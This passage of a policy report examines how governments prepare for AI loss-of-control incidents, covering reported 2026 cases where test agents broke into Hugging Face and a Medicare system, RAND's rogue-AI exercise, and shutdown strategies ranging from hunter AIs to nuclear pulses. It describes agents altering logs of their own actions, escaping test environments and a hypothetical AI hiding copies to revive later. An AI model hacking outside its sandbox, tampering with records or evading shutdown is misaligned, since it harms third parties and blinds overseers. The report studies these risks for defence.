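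If both efforts succeed, the government will receive reports from developers and from victims, and could compare them. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. An agency with both parts might have connected them sooner, especially if it also had reports from other victims. However, OpenAI did not find its part until 20 July, so a reporting system would not have made much difference without better monitoring at OpenAI.

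Michael's role may be a problem because he has spent much of 2026 defending the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic would have to send its most embarrassing reports to a system he helped design. Companies are more likely to report near-misses to an office that has no dispute with them. Involving the Pentagon is reasonable because it has strong technical staff and experience with secret information, but a civilian agency would probably get more candid reports.

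### Senators, states and the Federal Trade Commission

While the White House asked for cooperation, other officials opened investigations. Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). State attorneys general had also demanded documents from the company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the attack can't have been its original cause.

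These inquiries could uncover information the companies have not volunteered, such as why OpenAI's staff advised on 27 June that the hacking test need not stop. But they examine past events, and a company facing several of them may become more cautious about what its employees write down. The October guidance calls for developers to keep detailed records of near-misses and accepted risks, which would also be especially useful to an opposing lawyer.

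On 14 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set safety standards and test models more rigorously for security threats, including the models' ability to escape test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The guidance two days later recommended independent testing but did not require it.

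A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill might not apply to Anthropic while the company is banned from Pentagon contracts, even though its models took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK AISI tests.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The federal guidance mostly encourages sharing, but California and New York have passed laws that require reporting.

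| Rule | Deadline for telling the government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guidance | None for voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses | Published 16 October 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
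| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A 72-hour deadline starting from OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach would have expired on 14 August, and a 15-day deadline on 26 August. Services Australia did not hear about the breach until 10 September. On this comparison, either state's deadline looks much better than the voluntary approach.

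The California law might not have applied to the breach. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent reading program files and statistics on a public health website probably doesn't meet this definition. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting it, because agents tried to alter the logs of their actions. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test, and California could answer that ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception.

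The narrow definition may help explain why GovAI did not find mandatory reports among the ways the public learned about the summer's incidents, although California's law had been in force since January. The federal agencies' broader definition easily covers both events, and even near-misses, but developers have no reporting deadline and face no penalty for not reporting. A law that combined the federal definition with New York's 72-hour deadline would require reports of far more incidents. It would also produce many trivial reports unless it had a severity threshold, which is another reason for the agencies to finish their scale.

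A report to a state government doesn't necessarily reach the victim, either. Services Australia needed to know that a stranger could run commands on its server, and it would not have learned this from a confidential notice to an office in Sacramento.

### The information-sharing law

Companies that want to warn one another about attacks depend heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (The act is often confused with the cyber agency, which has the same initials.) The law protects companies from claims that they broke wiretapping or surveillance rules by monitoring their networks for threats, and it encourages them to share what they find with each other and the government.

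Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, then revived it with a short extension. When the task force met on 12 November 2026, the advisers discussed how to make victims feel safe about reporting attacks. According to CNA, the law was due to expire that December, so victims might soon lose the main protection they already had.

If the law lapsed, a hospital could still legally report an attack to CISA or the police, but its lawyers might want to check each file before the hospital shared it, which could add days to an urgent response. Even if renewed, the law would not cover every control incident, because it concerns threats to computer systems. It would probably have offered little protection to anyone sharing details of the false tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the police.

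## Exercises for an AI outside anyone's control

NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their October guidance for operators who can still stop their own agents. RAND, a Californian research organisation that became known for its studies of nuclear strategy, has considered what the US government could do if nobody could stop an agent. In 2025 its staff ran an exercise in which 50 officials and analysts responded to a fictional crisis of this kind. A staff member then examined three drastic technical remedies and found none likely to work reliably.

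### Four meetings about a robot insurgency

The crisis belongs to a series of simulations called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although experts disagree about the definition. There have been hundreds of simulations so far, according to RAND's page about the programme, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several scenarios, in which 119 people in ten sessions had to deal with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

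The scenario about losing control of AI is the "robot insurgency". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Players represented the interests of their assigned office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. At the end of each turn, they had to recommend a course of action to the president.

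Seven of the 50 players were current or former heads of government bodies or similarly senior officials, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between sessions. Everyone in the last session had worked in government, but 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, most of them junior.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

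The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

### What the players asked for

In every session, the players wanted to know who was responsible, and particularly whether China was involved. They needed to know before choosing a response, because the best responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to stop China from exploiting the confusion around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, so a president who had wrongly blamed China and sent the fleet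 towards Taiwan would then have had to ask China for help.

Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing made them favour more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. This is dangerous because they were inclined to use more force when they understood less.

The participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But nobody in the room knew which machines were most at risk, whether the government could switch off only those, or what else would stop working if it did. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which was far too broad to act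 on. Many of the robots might also have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need.

In the second turn, players in every session wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives so they could try to communicate with it. In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise any of this.

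Players disagreed most sharply about whether the government should ask civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Some supported this, but others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed the question did not settle it. Players were also unsure whether the government should build its own team to analyse AI models quickly or borrow experts from AI companies, where most such experts work. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, and two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights of fitting them so widely.

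Smith and colleagues concluded that, before a crisis, the government needs a way to analyse AI systems and attribute attacks quickly, critical infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. Players in all four sessions also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

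### What role-play can and cannot show

RAND's four sessions are not good evidence of what a real president would do. The players had two hours and faced no real consequences. RAND mostly invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they may well have taken the threat more seriously than an actual cabinet would. The designers also adjusted the scenario between sessions.

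The scenario influenced the answers. RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control, and people who have just heard that rogue agents are seizing factories will naturally ask for a way to switch factories off. The sessions also did not test whether anything the players asked for would have helped. RAND hopes to test this in later runs, for instance by giving some players the ability to attribute the attack quickly and seeing what changes.

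Role-play is better at revealing questions that nobody has answered. If officials discover during an exercise that they have no list of systems to unplug, the government really does lack one, even if the robots in the scenario are imaginary. The concern about attribution also looks well founded after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when a week passed between the company cutting off the intruder and anyone learning whose agents were involved. However, any cybersecurity specialist could have predicted without an exercise that attribution would be difficult.

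The scenario may have made this too easy for the players, because the designers gave them a confirmed answer after a week. In July the answer came from matching Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's. An AI running on stolen computers might leave no such records with its developer, so investigators could take much longer to rule out China.

### Three ways to fight an AI everywhere at once

The players' idea of using an electromagnetic pulse is common. Michael Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three of them. He chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might, in theory, carry out alone and at short notice. He considered them only for the most extreme case, in which an AI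 has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government.

#### An AI to hunt the AI

One option is to release a specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The Morris worm did something similar by accident in 1988, when its copies slowed the machines they infected. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for the rogue AI on each computer and delete it.

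These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options and need the least cooperation from other countries, although using them would involve breaking into those countries' computers. They would also be hard to control. A hunter that has to wait for human permission might lose to an opponent that doesn't, but one with complete freedom could become a second rogue AI. The vermin could carry a hidden off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal what it could. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, but they remain highly speculative.

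#### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it.

The networks that make up the internet constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the American government would need control of nearly all these companies, and most are probably outside the United States.

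The domain name system, which converts a website's name into a numerical address, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day if the servers were shut down. More importantly, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, because the names exist only for people's convenience.

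The most thorough method is to disconnect the cables. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would carry some of the rest. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree.

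All three methods would interfere with hospitals, banks, power plants and the armed forces, and none would destroy the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet. University staff faced a similar problem when they disconnected from the network in 1988. Vermeer considers an attack on the domain name system the most practical of the three, but doubts that it would stop a capable AI.

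#### A nuclear explosion at high altitude

The last option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to destroy the computers on which the AI runs. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a sudden high voltage in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a conductor only a centimetre long, enough to ruin small electronic components.

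The pulse weakens quickly with distance and inside buildings. A metal-clad building with no windows cuts it to about a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take around 150 explosions:

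$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}^2}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2} = 150$$

They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, and nobody knows how much.

The collateral damage could include the electricity grid, which people need more than a well-prepared AI does. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover before people do. Other nuclear powers could not distinguish this option from the start of an American nuclear attack and might retaliate, so the United States would in practice need its rivals' agreement, even though it could physically act alone. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is running in, they would do better to cut the power to them.

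Vermeer suggests that the three options might work better in combination, starting with the hunting AI, then an internet shutdown, with the nuclear option as a last resort. The hunting AI would go first because, if it travels over the internet, it can't reach much after a shutdown. Even the combination might fail. More usefully, he concludes that governments should plan together beforehand, because an agreed set of local and national shutdowns would do less harm than one country acting alone against the whole world. He deliberately left local measures out of his study, so his pessimistic findings don't apply to them.

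### Two plans for a loss of control

Four months earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), by other RAND researchers, had set out what governments and companies should prepare. The researchers worried mainly that nobody would recognise the emergency in time. Governments and developers had not agreed which abilities or warning signs mattered, and companies' safety policies did not clearly define when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended on the developers' own tests, with little outside checking, and models may behave differently in a test.

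They recommended a shared definition and shared criteria for detection, escalation procedures that developers regularly practise, protected channels for employees who want to report a danger, and better tracking of large computing resources. They also said governments should consider making companies report risks and incidents. They wanted developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and called for more research on containment because firewalls and malware scanners might not be enough.

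The 2026 framework by Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, covers the situation these recommendations address least. It leaves out detection and assumes that control has already been lost in the narrow sense. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and the only option is to make such a loss less likely beforehand. If regaining it is possible but very costly, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

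When an AI resists, the response should escalate, with each step authorised at a higher level and kept in place until officials confirm that the threat is gone. An accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, calls for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-outs like those that halt a stock market during a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They are designed to be reset quickly. Gruetzemacher grades both kinds of response by how much infrastructure they affect.

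| Class | What it affects | If an AI is resisting | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches and compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Important parts of networks, data centres or robot fleets | Shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, prearranged splitting of national networks |
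| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power and factories | Widespread shutdown, accepting catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Governments should move to a higher class only when the incident would do at least roughly as much damage as the shutdown. The bar for Class 2 is extraordinarily high, since losing power, food distribution and medical supplies could affect billions of people. Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident is much like the events of July 2026. In the example, an agent in a data centre attacks outside computers, and the developer ends it and then either stops testing the model or tests it more securely.

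Containment alone leaves the AI in existence. In one of his examples, the AI has hidden pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and revives it when governments relax their restrictions. He would therefore restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" until experts had checked them. He also thinks Vermeer's hunting AI would be more useful at this stage than in the initial emergency, because a shutdown can cut off an AI's power or network connections faster than a hunter can.

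The framework's weak point is that officials have to know whether an AI is resisting them before they can choose between an automatic cut-out and a campaign of escalation. In August 2026, OpenAI and its outside investigators still disagreed about what the agents had wanted from Hugging Face, even though the investigators had been able to read the agents' reasoning. Gruetzemacher also wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but admits that it may not come quickly. He raises the possibility of a shutdown that begins by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. A false alarm could then cut off a country's electricity, much as a false target triggered the launch of a Patriot missile in 2003.

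Somani and colleagues' plan is stronger on who should notice the emergency and whom to tell, while Gruetzemacher's is more specific about what to switch off. Both ask developers to prepare, and Gruetzemacher thinks developers are probably the only people who could stop a resisting AI before it requires a Class 1 response. The warning signs, including RAND's, are not settled yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including covert scheming and the manipulation of human operators, but a clever AI would have good reason to hide both.

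Gruetzemacher puts most hope in preparing society for the shutdown. Leaders will be more willing to cut the power if people can still eat, so he would begin with food supplies, medicines and spare electrical capacity. He also proposes that robots should need regular permission from human-controlled equipment to keep working, and that people should be able to shut down power stations by hand, without software. These measures would also be useful in an ordinary war or natural disaster.

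His hope that good engineering can restrain even a superintelligent AI is more contentious. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that if this worked, it would also protect people from a criminal, a hostile state or a company that controlled such an AI. The benefit would be enormous, but the claim that it can work needs stronger evidence than RAND's theoretical work has so far provided.

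### China's emergency plans

China has added AI to its existing disaster management system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

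The general Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Authorities have used these four phases for epidemics and industrial accidents, and in September 2025 a national standards committee applied them to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The American agencies had still not produced a severity scale in October 2026.

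The Chinese rules are less advanced on the dangers in RAND's scenario. Before releasing a public chatbot, a developer must pass a security assessment that covers matters such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability. A separate safety framework names the loss of human control as a risk, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing measures mainly address harmful content and security breaches. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare these proposals, which belong to the prevention and monitoring phases, to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

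China may find it easier to decide which officials are in charge, because it has added AI to a system they already know. They would still have to work out how to stop an AI that had spread to computers in 50 countries. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* warned that "reporting is not response" and that the United States lacked even a general federal plan for a system that crossed a dangerous threshold. The American guidance of October 2026 partly fills this gap, but only for operators and their own agents.

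### Are the planners preparing for the wrong thing?

Sceptics can reasonably object that these scenarios are speculative and take attention from ordinary failures. The planners concede the first half. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical, and their RAND colleague Rich Girven describes the field as "still largely speculative". The robot insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and that period passed without one. (RAND sets these exercises only 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving quickly and it wants to explore what a crisis could look like in the short term.)

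The second half of the objection is more serious, because senior officials have little time. While RAND's players discussed how to communicate with a rogue AI, staff at Services Australia checked their inbox for security reports once a day. A two-hour exercise about that inbox might have saved a day and a half in September 2026. That year's incidents required someone at OpenAI to stop a test after an alert, and none required an internet shutdown.

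*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national security leaders seldom get to choose their crises. President George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of September 2001, and the Biden administration wanted a stable relationship with Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind such events but had not planned for the worst results. The paper concludes that leaders should be ready to adapt whether or not they expect much from AI, and that some ideas that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

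This is a good argument for having plans, but it would apply equally well to an asteroid, so it doesn't show which plans to make first. A better defence is that much of what the players wanted would also help in an ordinary cyberattack. A hospital attacked by criminals also needs backups, a way to communicate without its usual network, and quick advice about who is attacking it. Governments can pay for these things without deciding whether a robot insurgency is likely.

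Planners can also choose less exotic scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, helped run a day of AI scenarios in 2025, according to *AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI.

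Measures such as AIs that hunt other AIs and nuclear electromagnetic pulses have no ordinary use. They are still worth studying on paper, because this costs very little and a panicked president might otherwise first hear about them from someone who believes they would work. Building them would be much harder to justify while agencies still lack a list of which systems to disconnect.

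## Why understanding lags behind the response

After one simulated week, RAND told the players in its robot exercise that an AI was behind the attacks. Real responders have to work out the cause themselves, and from 1988 to 2026 they often began disconnecting machines, repairing software or signing orders before they knew what they were dealing with. There are at least five possible explanations for this lag. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, and a government that relies on the wrong one may pay for a remedy that doesn't help.

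### The developer has the records

The simplest explanation is that the people who know most about a system work for the company that built it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies: an AI that escapes control, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. In the first and third, the developer's staff were among the first to see the danger, and the government might have heard about it late or not at all. An executive order then in force required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to run any. A company that noticed something alarming outside a formal test did not have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

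If this explanation is right, a developer should understand an incident well before officials do, and how long officials take should depend on when the developer decides to tell them. The Medicare breach fits, since OpenAI knew about it for 30 days before it told Services Australia. The attack on Hugging Face fits badly, because OpenAI was the last to learn that the agents were its own, even though it held the fullest records of what they had done. A company may hold billions of records without having read them, so this explanation accounts only for the delay after a developer examines its records.

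### People see what they expect to see

Staff who do look may misread what they find. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this problem at NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals, called O-rings, in its booster rocket joints after earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they worked out what had gone wrong and applied a fix, such as heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about the cold weather before the last launch, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

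Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book. She argued that each decision made sense to the people who took it, not that they had broken the rules. Almost every mission came back with something slightly wrong, so damage that looked ominous after the accident had looked ordinary before it. In *Risk in the rules*, a Times Higher Education interview, she attributes the launch to an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, explains to hospital staff that people tend to fit a possible warning into what they already believe instead of treating it as a reason to change their minds. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after its staff had grown used to debris from the foam insulation.

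Vaughan's account predicts that investigators will find warnings on file, and that the people who received them had most of the relevant facts. OpenAI's decision of 27 June matches this closely, because on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. But the shuttle had flown 24 times before the launch Vaughan studied, whereas OpenAI's staff had known about the agents' odd behaviour for only about a month, so they may have misjudged one alert without having learned to tolerate a danger.

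A faster kind of misreading happens when people put something new to them in the nearest familiar category. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent but did not suspect that a developer was testing it, and Services Australia treated a report of a break-in as a tip about a software flaw. A checklist question ("Could this be somebody's test?") might have helped both organisations. It would help staff less if they see such alarms every week and have stopped worrying about them.

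### Rules that arrive late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about new technology that people still cite. Genus and Stirling quote it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, a society can still control it but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that the early ignorance is hard to overcome because many effects appear only after companies have turned a technology into products, sold them widely and made other people depend on them.

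The legal scholar Gary Marchant is more concerned with speed. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. He expects this mismatch, the "pacing problem", to leave some problems governed by outdated rules and others with no oversight at all. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) connects the pacing problem to understanding. Lawmakers cannot choose a sensible principle, and judges cannot apply one, without understanding the facts, and regulations often describe an earlier version of a technology.

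Both writers would expect officials to reach for laws made for something else, as Italy did with privacy law in 2023 and the US Commerce Department did with export law in 2026. But the second half of Collingridge's dilemma fits these cases poorly, because control was quick. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, although this disrupted its customers. The dilemma applies much better to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once released.

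Having a rule in place beforehand doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Knight Capital's router failed, a rule already required brokers to control erroneous orders. Late rules explain well why officials used awkward legal tools, but they don't explain as well why officials misjudged the system.

### Too few people and no clear lead

Wasil and colleagues divide an emergency into detection, escalation and response, and escalation is the easiest to overlook. They imagine a junior official who receives an alarming report about an AI model and doesn't know whom to tell, or who tells a superior who dismisses it because they lack the background to see why it matters. Something similar happened in Australia, where the AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after the email arrived.

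CISA is the American agency best placed to notice that several victims have the same problem, and it has lost many of its staff. In its budget proposal for 2026, the administration sought to cut the agency's workforce from 3,732 to 2,649, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. By the end of 2025 more than a third of the staff had left. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary estimated that CISA needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year.

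The White House announced on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). Six days earlier, senators heard at a hearing that the agency was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 size. Even if all 400 arrive and nobody else leaves, it will remain several hundred short of that size.

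The hiring also conflicts with the administration's budget plans. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the 2027 proposal would cut about 867 positions and $385 million. ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* puts the cuts at about 900 jobs and $700 million.

CISA's loss of knowledge may be a worse problem than its loss of staff. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked government auditors to investigate the cuts, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). They complained that little was known about how CISA had replaced the knowledge that departing staff took with them. Even a recruit with good technical skills has to learn which utility to call in an emergency.

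CISA's October strategy contains little about AI. It also moves away from "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for any kind of disruption, towards detecting and evicting adversaries (as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026)). That approach is better suited to foreign hackers than to a stray test agent, which may have no adversary behind it.

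Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October. The same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could matter more than its modest funding suggests, because it would give officials an obvious place to call when an incident puzzles them.

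If a lack of capacity were the main reason understanding lags, well-equipped bodies would understand events sooner, and the evidence for that is mixed. UK AISI identified its own agents' unauthorised actions and published them within days. But OpenAI was slow even though it had money, specialists and the relevant records. A fully staffed CISA probably wouldn't have identified the July agents any earlier, because the evidence that settled the matter belonged to two private companies.

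### Accidents that nobody can follow at the time

The last explanation is that some systems are too complicated for anyone to understand while they are failing. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the sociologist Perrow, is the best-known source for this explanation. It examines the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and operators could easily have dealt with any one alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were accurate but misleading. Pressure was rising in one part of the cooling system while it fell in the reactor core. The operators watched the rising pressure and cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made the accident worse. Over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident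 had not seen what the others had missed.

Perrow called this a "normal accident", by which he meant that such accidents are unavoidable in certain systems, though they may be rare. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives two conditions. The system's parts must interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe directly. The parts must also be "tightly coupled", meaning that events follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam meets only the second condition, because its parts interact in simple ways. A university is complicated but loosely coupled, since someone else can take an absent teacher's class.

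Perrow wrote that normal accidents are "incomprehensible when they occur", so operators assume that something familiar is happening and act on that assumption. His theory predicts that even the builder's experts will be baffled at first, as they were at Three Mile Island. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this theory. Nobody had designed the agents to leave one another notes, and OpenAI and its outside investigators later disagreed about what the notes were for.

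AI may be a harder case than the one Perrow had in mind. Engineers at Three Mile Island understood each part of the plant but not how the parts could interact. An AI agent contains a model whose behaviour even its makers struggle to explain. Wasil and colleagues think it plausible that research on explaining and controlling AI will keep falling behind research on making it more powerful.

A developer could use the theory to excuse almost anything, but Perrow refused to count Challenger, the Chernobyl nuclear explosion or the Bhopal chemical disaster in India as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. By his standard, the attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify either, since OpenAI's staff had an alert and the power to stop the test two weeks before the break-in.

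### Acting without understanding, and waiting for it

People can often contain a danger that they don't understand, so the lag may be less of a problem than the five explanations suggest. According to The Straits Times, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. They didn't need to know how a model finds a flaw to do this. Renaming the compiler worked against the Morris worm in 1988, and it didn't require people to understand the worm either.

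To contain a system, responders need to know a few facts, above all where it is running and whether it is safe to switch off. In July, OpenAI did not know all the places its research model was running, and Patriot crews in 2003 could not be sure that holding fire was safe.

There is also a respectable argument for waiting. Perrow observed that alarms always outnumber accidents, and that staff who shut down "for every little thing" would get nothing done. Whether to wait depends on how reliable the alarm is and what each mistake would cost. Suppose that a pause costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, that ignoring a real alarm costs *H*, and that a pause prevents the harm completely. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, a pause is worth its cost when

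$$pH > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

To take invented figures, suppose that halting a hacking test wastes $20,000 of computer and staff time, and a break-in at another company does $2 million of damage. The operator should halt the test whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real, even if nearly 99 in 100 halts are unnecessary. If the real figures are anything like these, unreliable alarms do not justify OpenAI's decision of 27 June or its month of checking before it warned Services Australia. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a much harder choice, because firing wrongly and failing to fire could both kill people.

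A more cynical objection is that some of this ignorance is convenient. Perrow noticed that owners like to describe an accident as "unique", meaning that nobody could have prevented it, or "discrete", meaning that it was caused by a single fault they have now repaired. Both labels limit their liability. Two months after Three Mile Island, the company that built the reactor blamed one faulty valve and operators who had not followed procedures, although its own experts at the site had found the event mysterious.

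A company that is protecting itself should make mistakes that flatter it, while one that is honestly confused should make both flattering and unflattering mistakes. OpenAI's record is mixed. Its first statement left out Hugging Face's help, but its August report volunteered embarrassing details. Governments have interests to protect too, as when an Australian minister praised the country's cyber defences after they had missed the Medicare breach. Vaughan's work is a good reason not to assume bad faith in either case, because NASA's managers had nothing to gain from losing a crew.

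### What each remedy would fix

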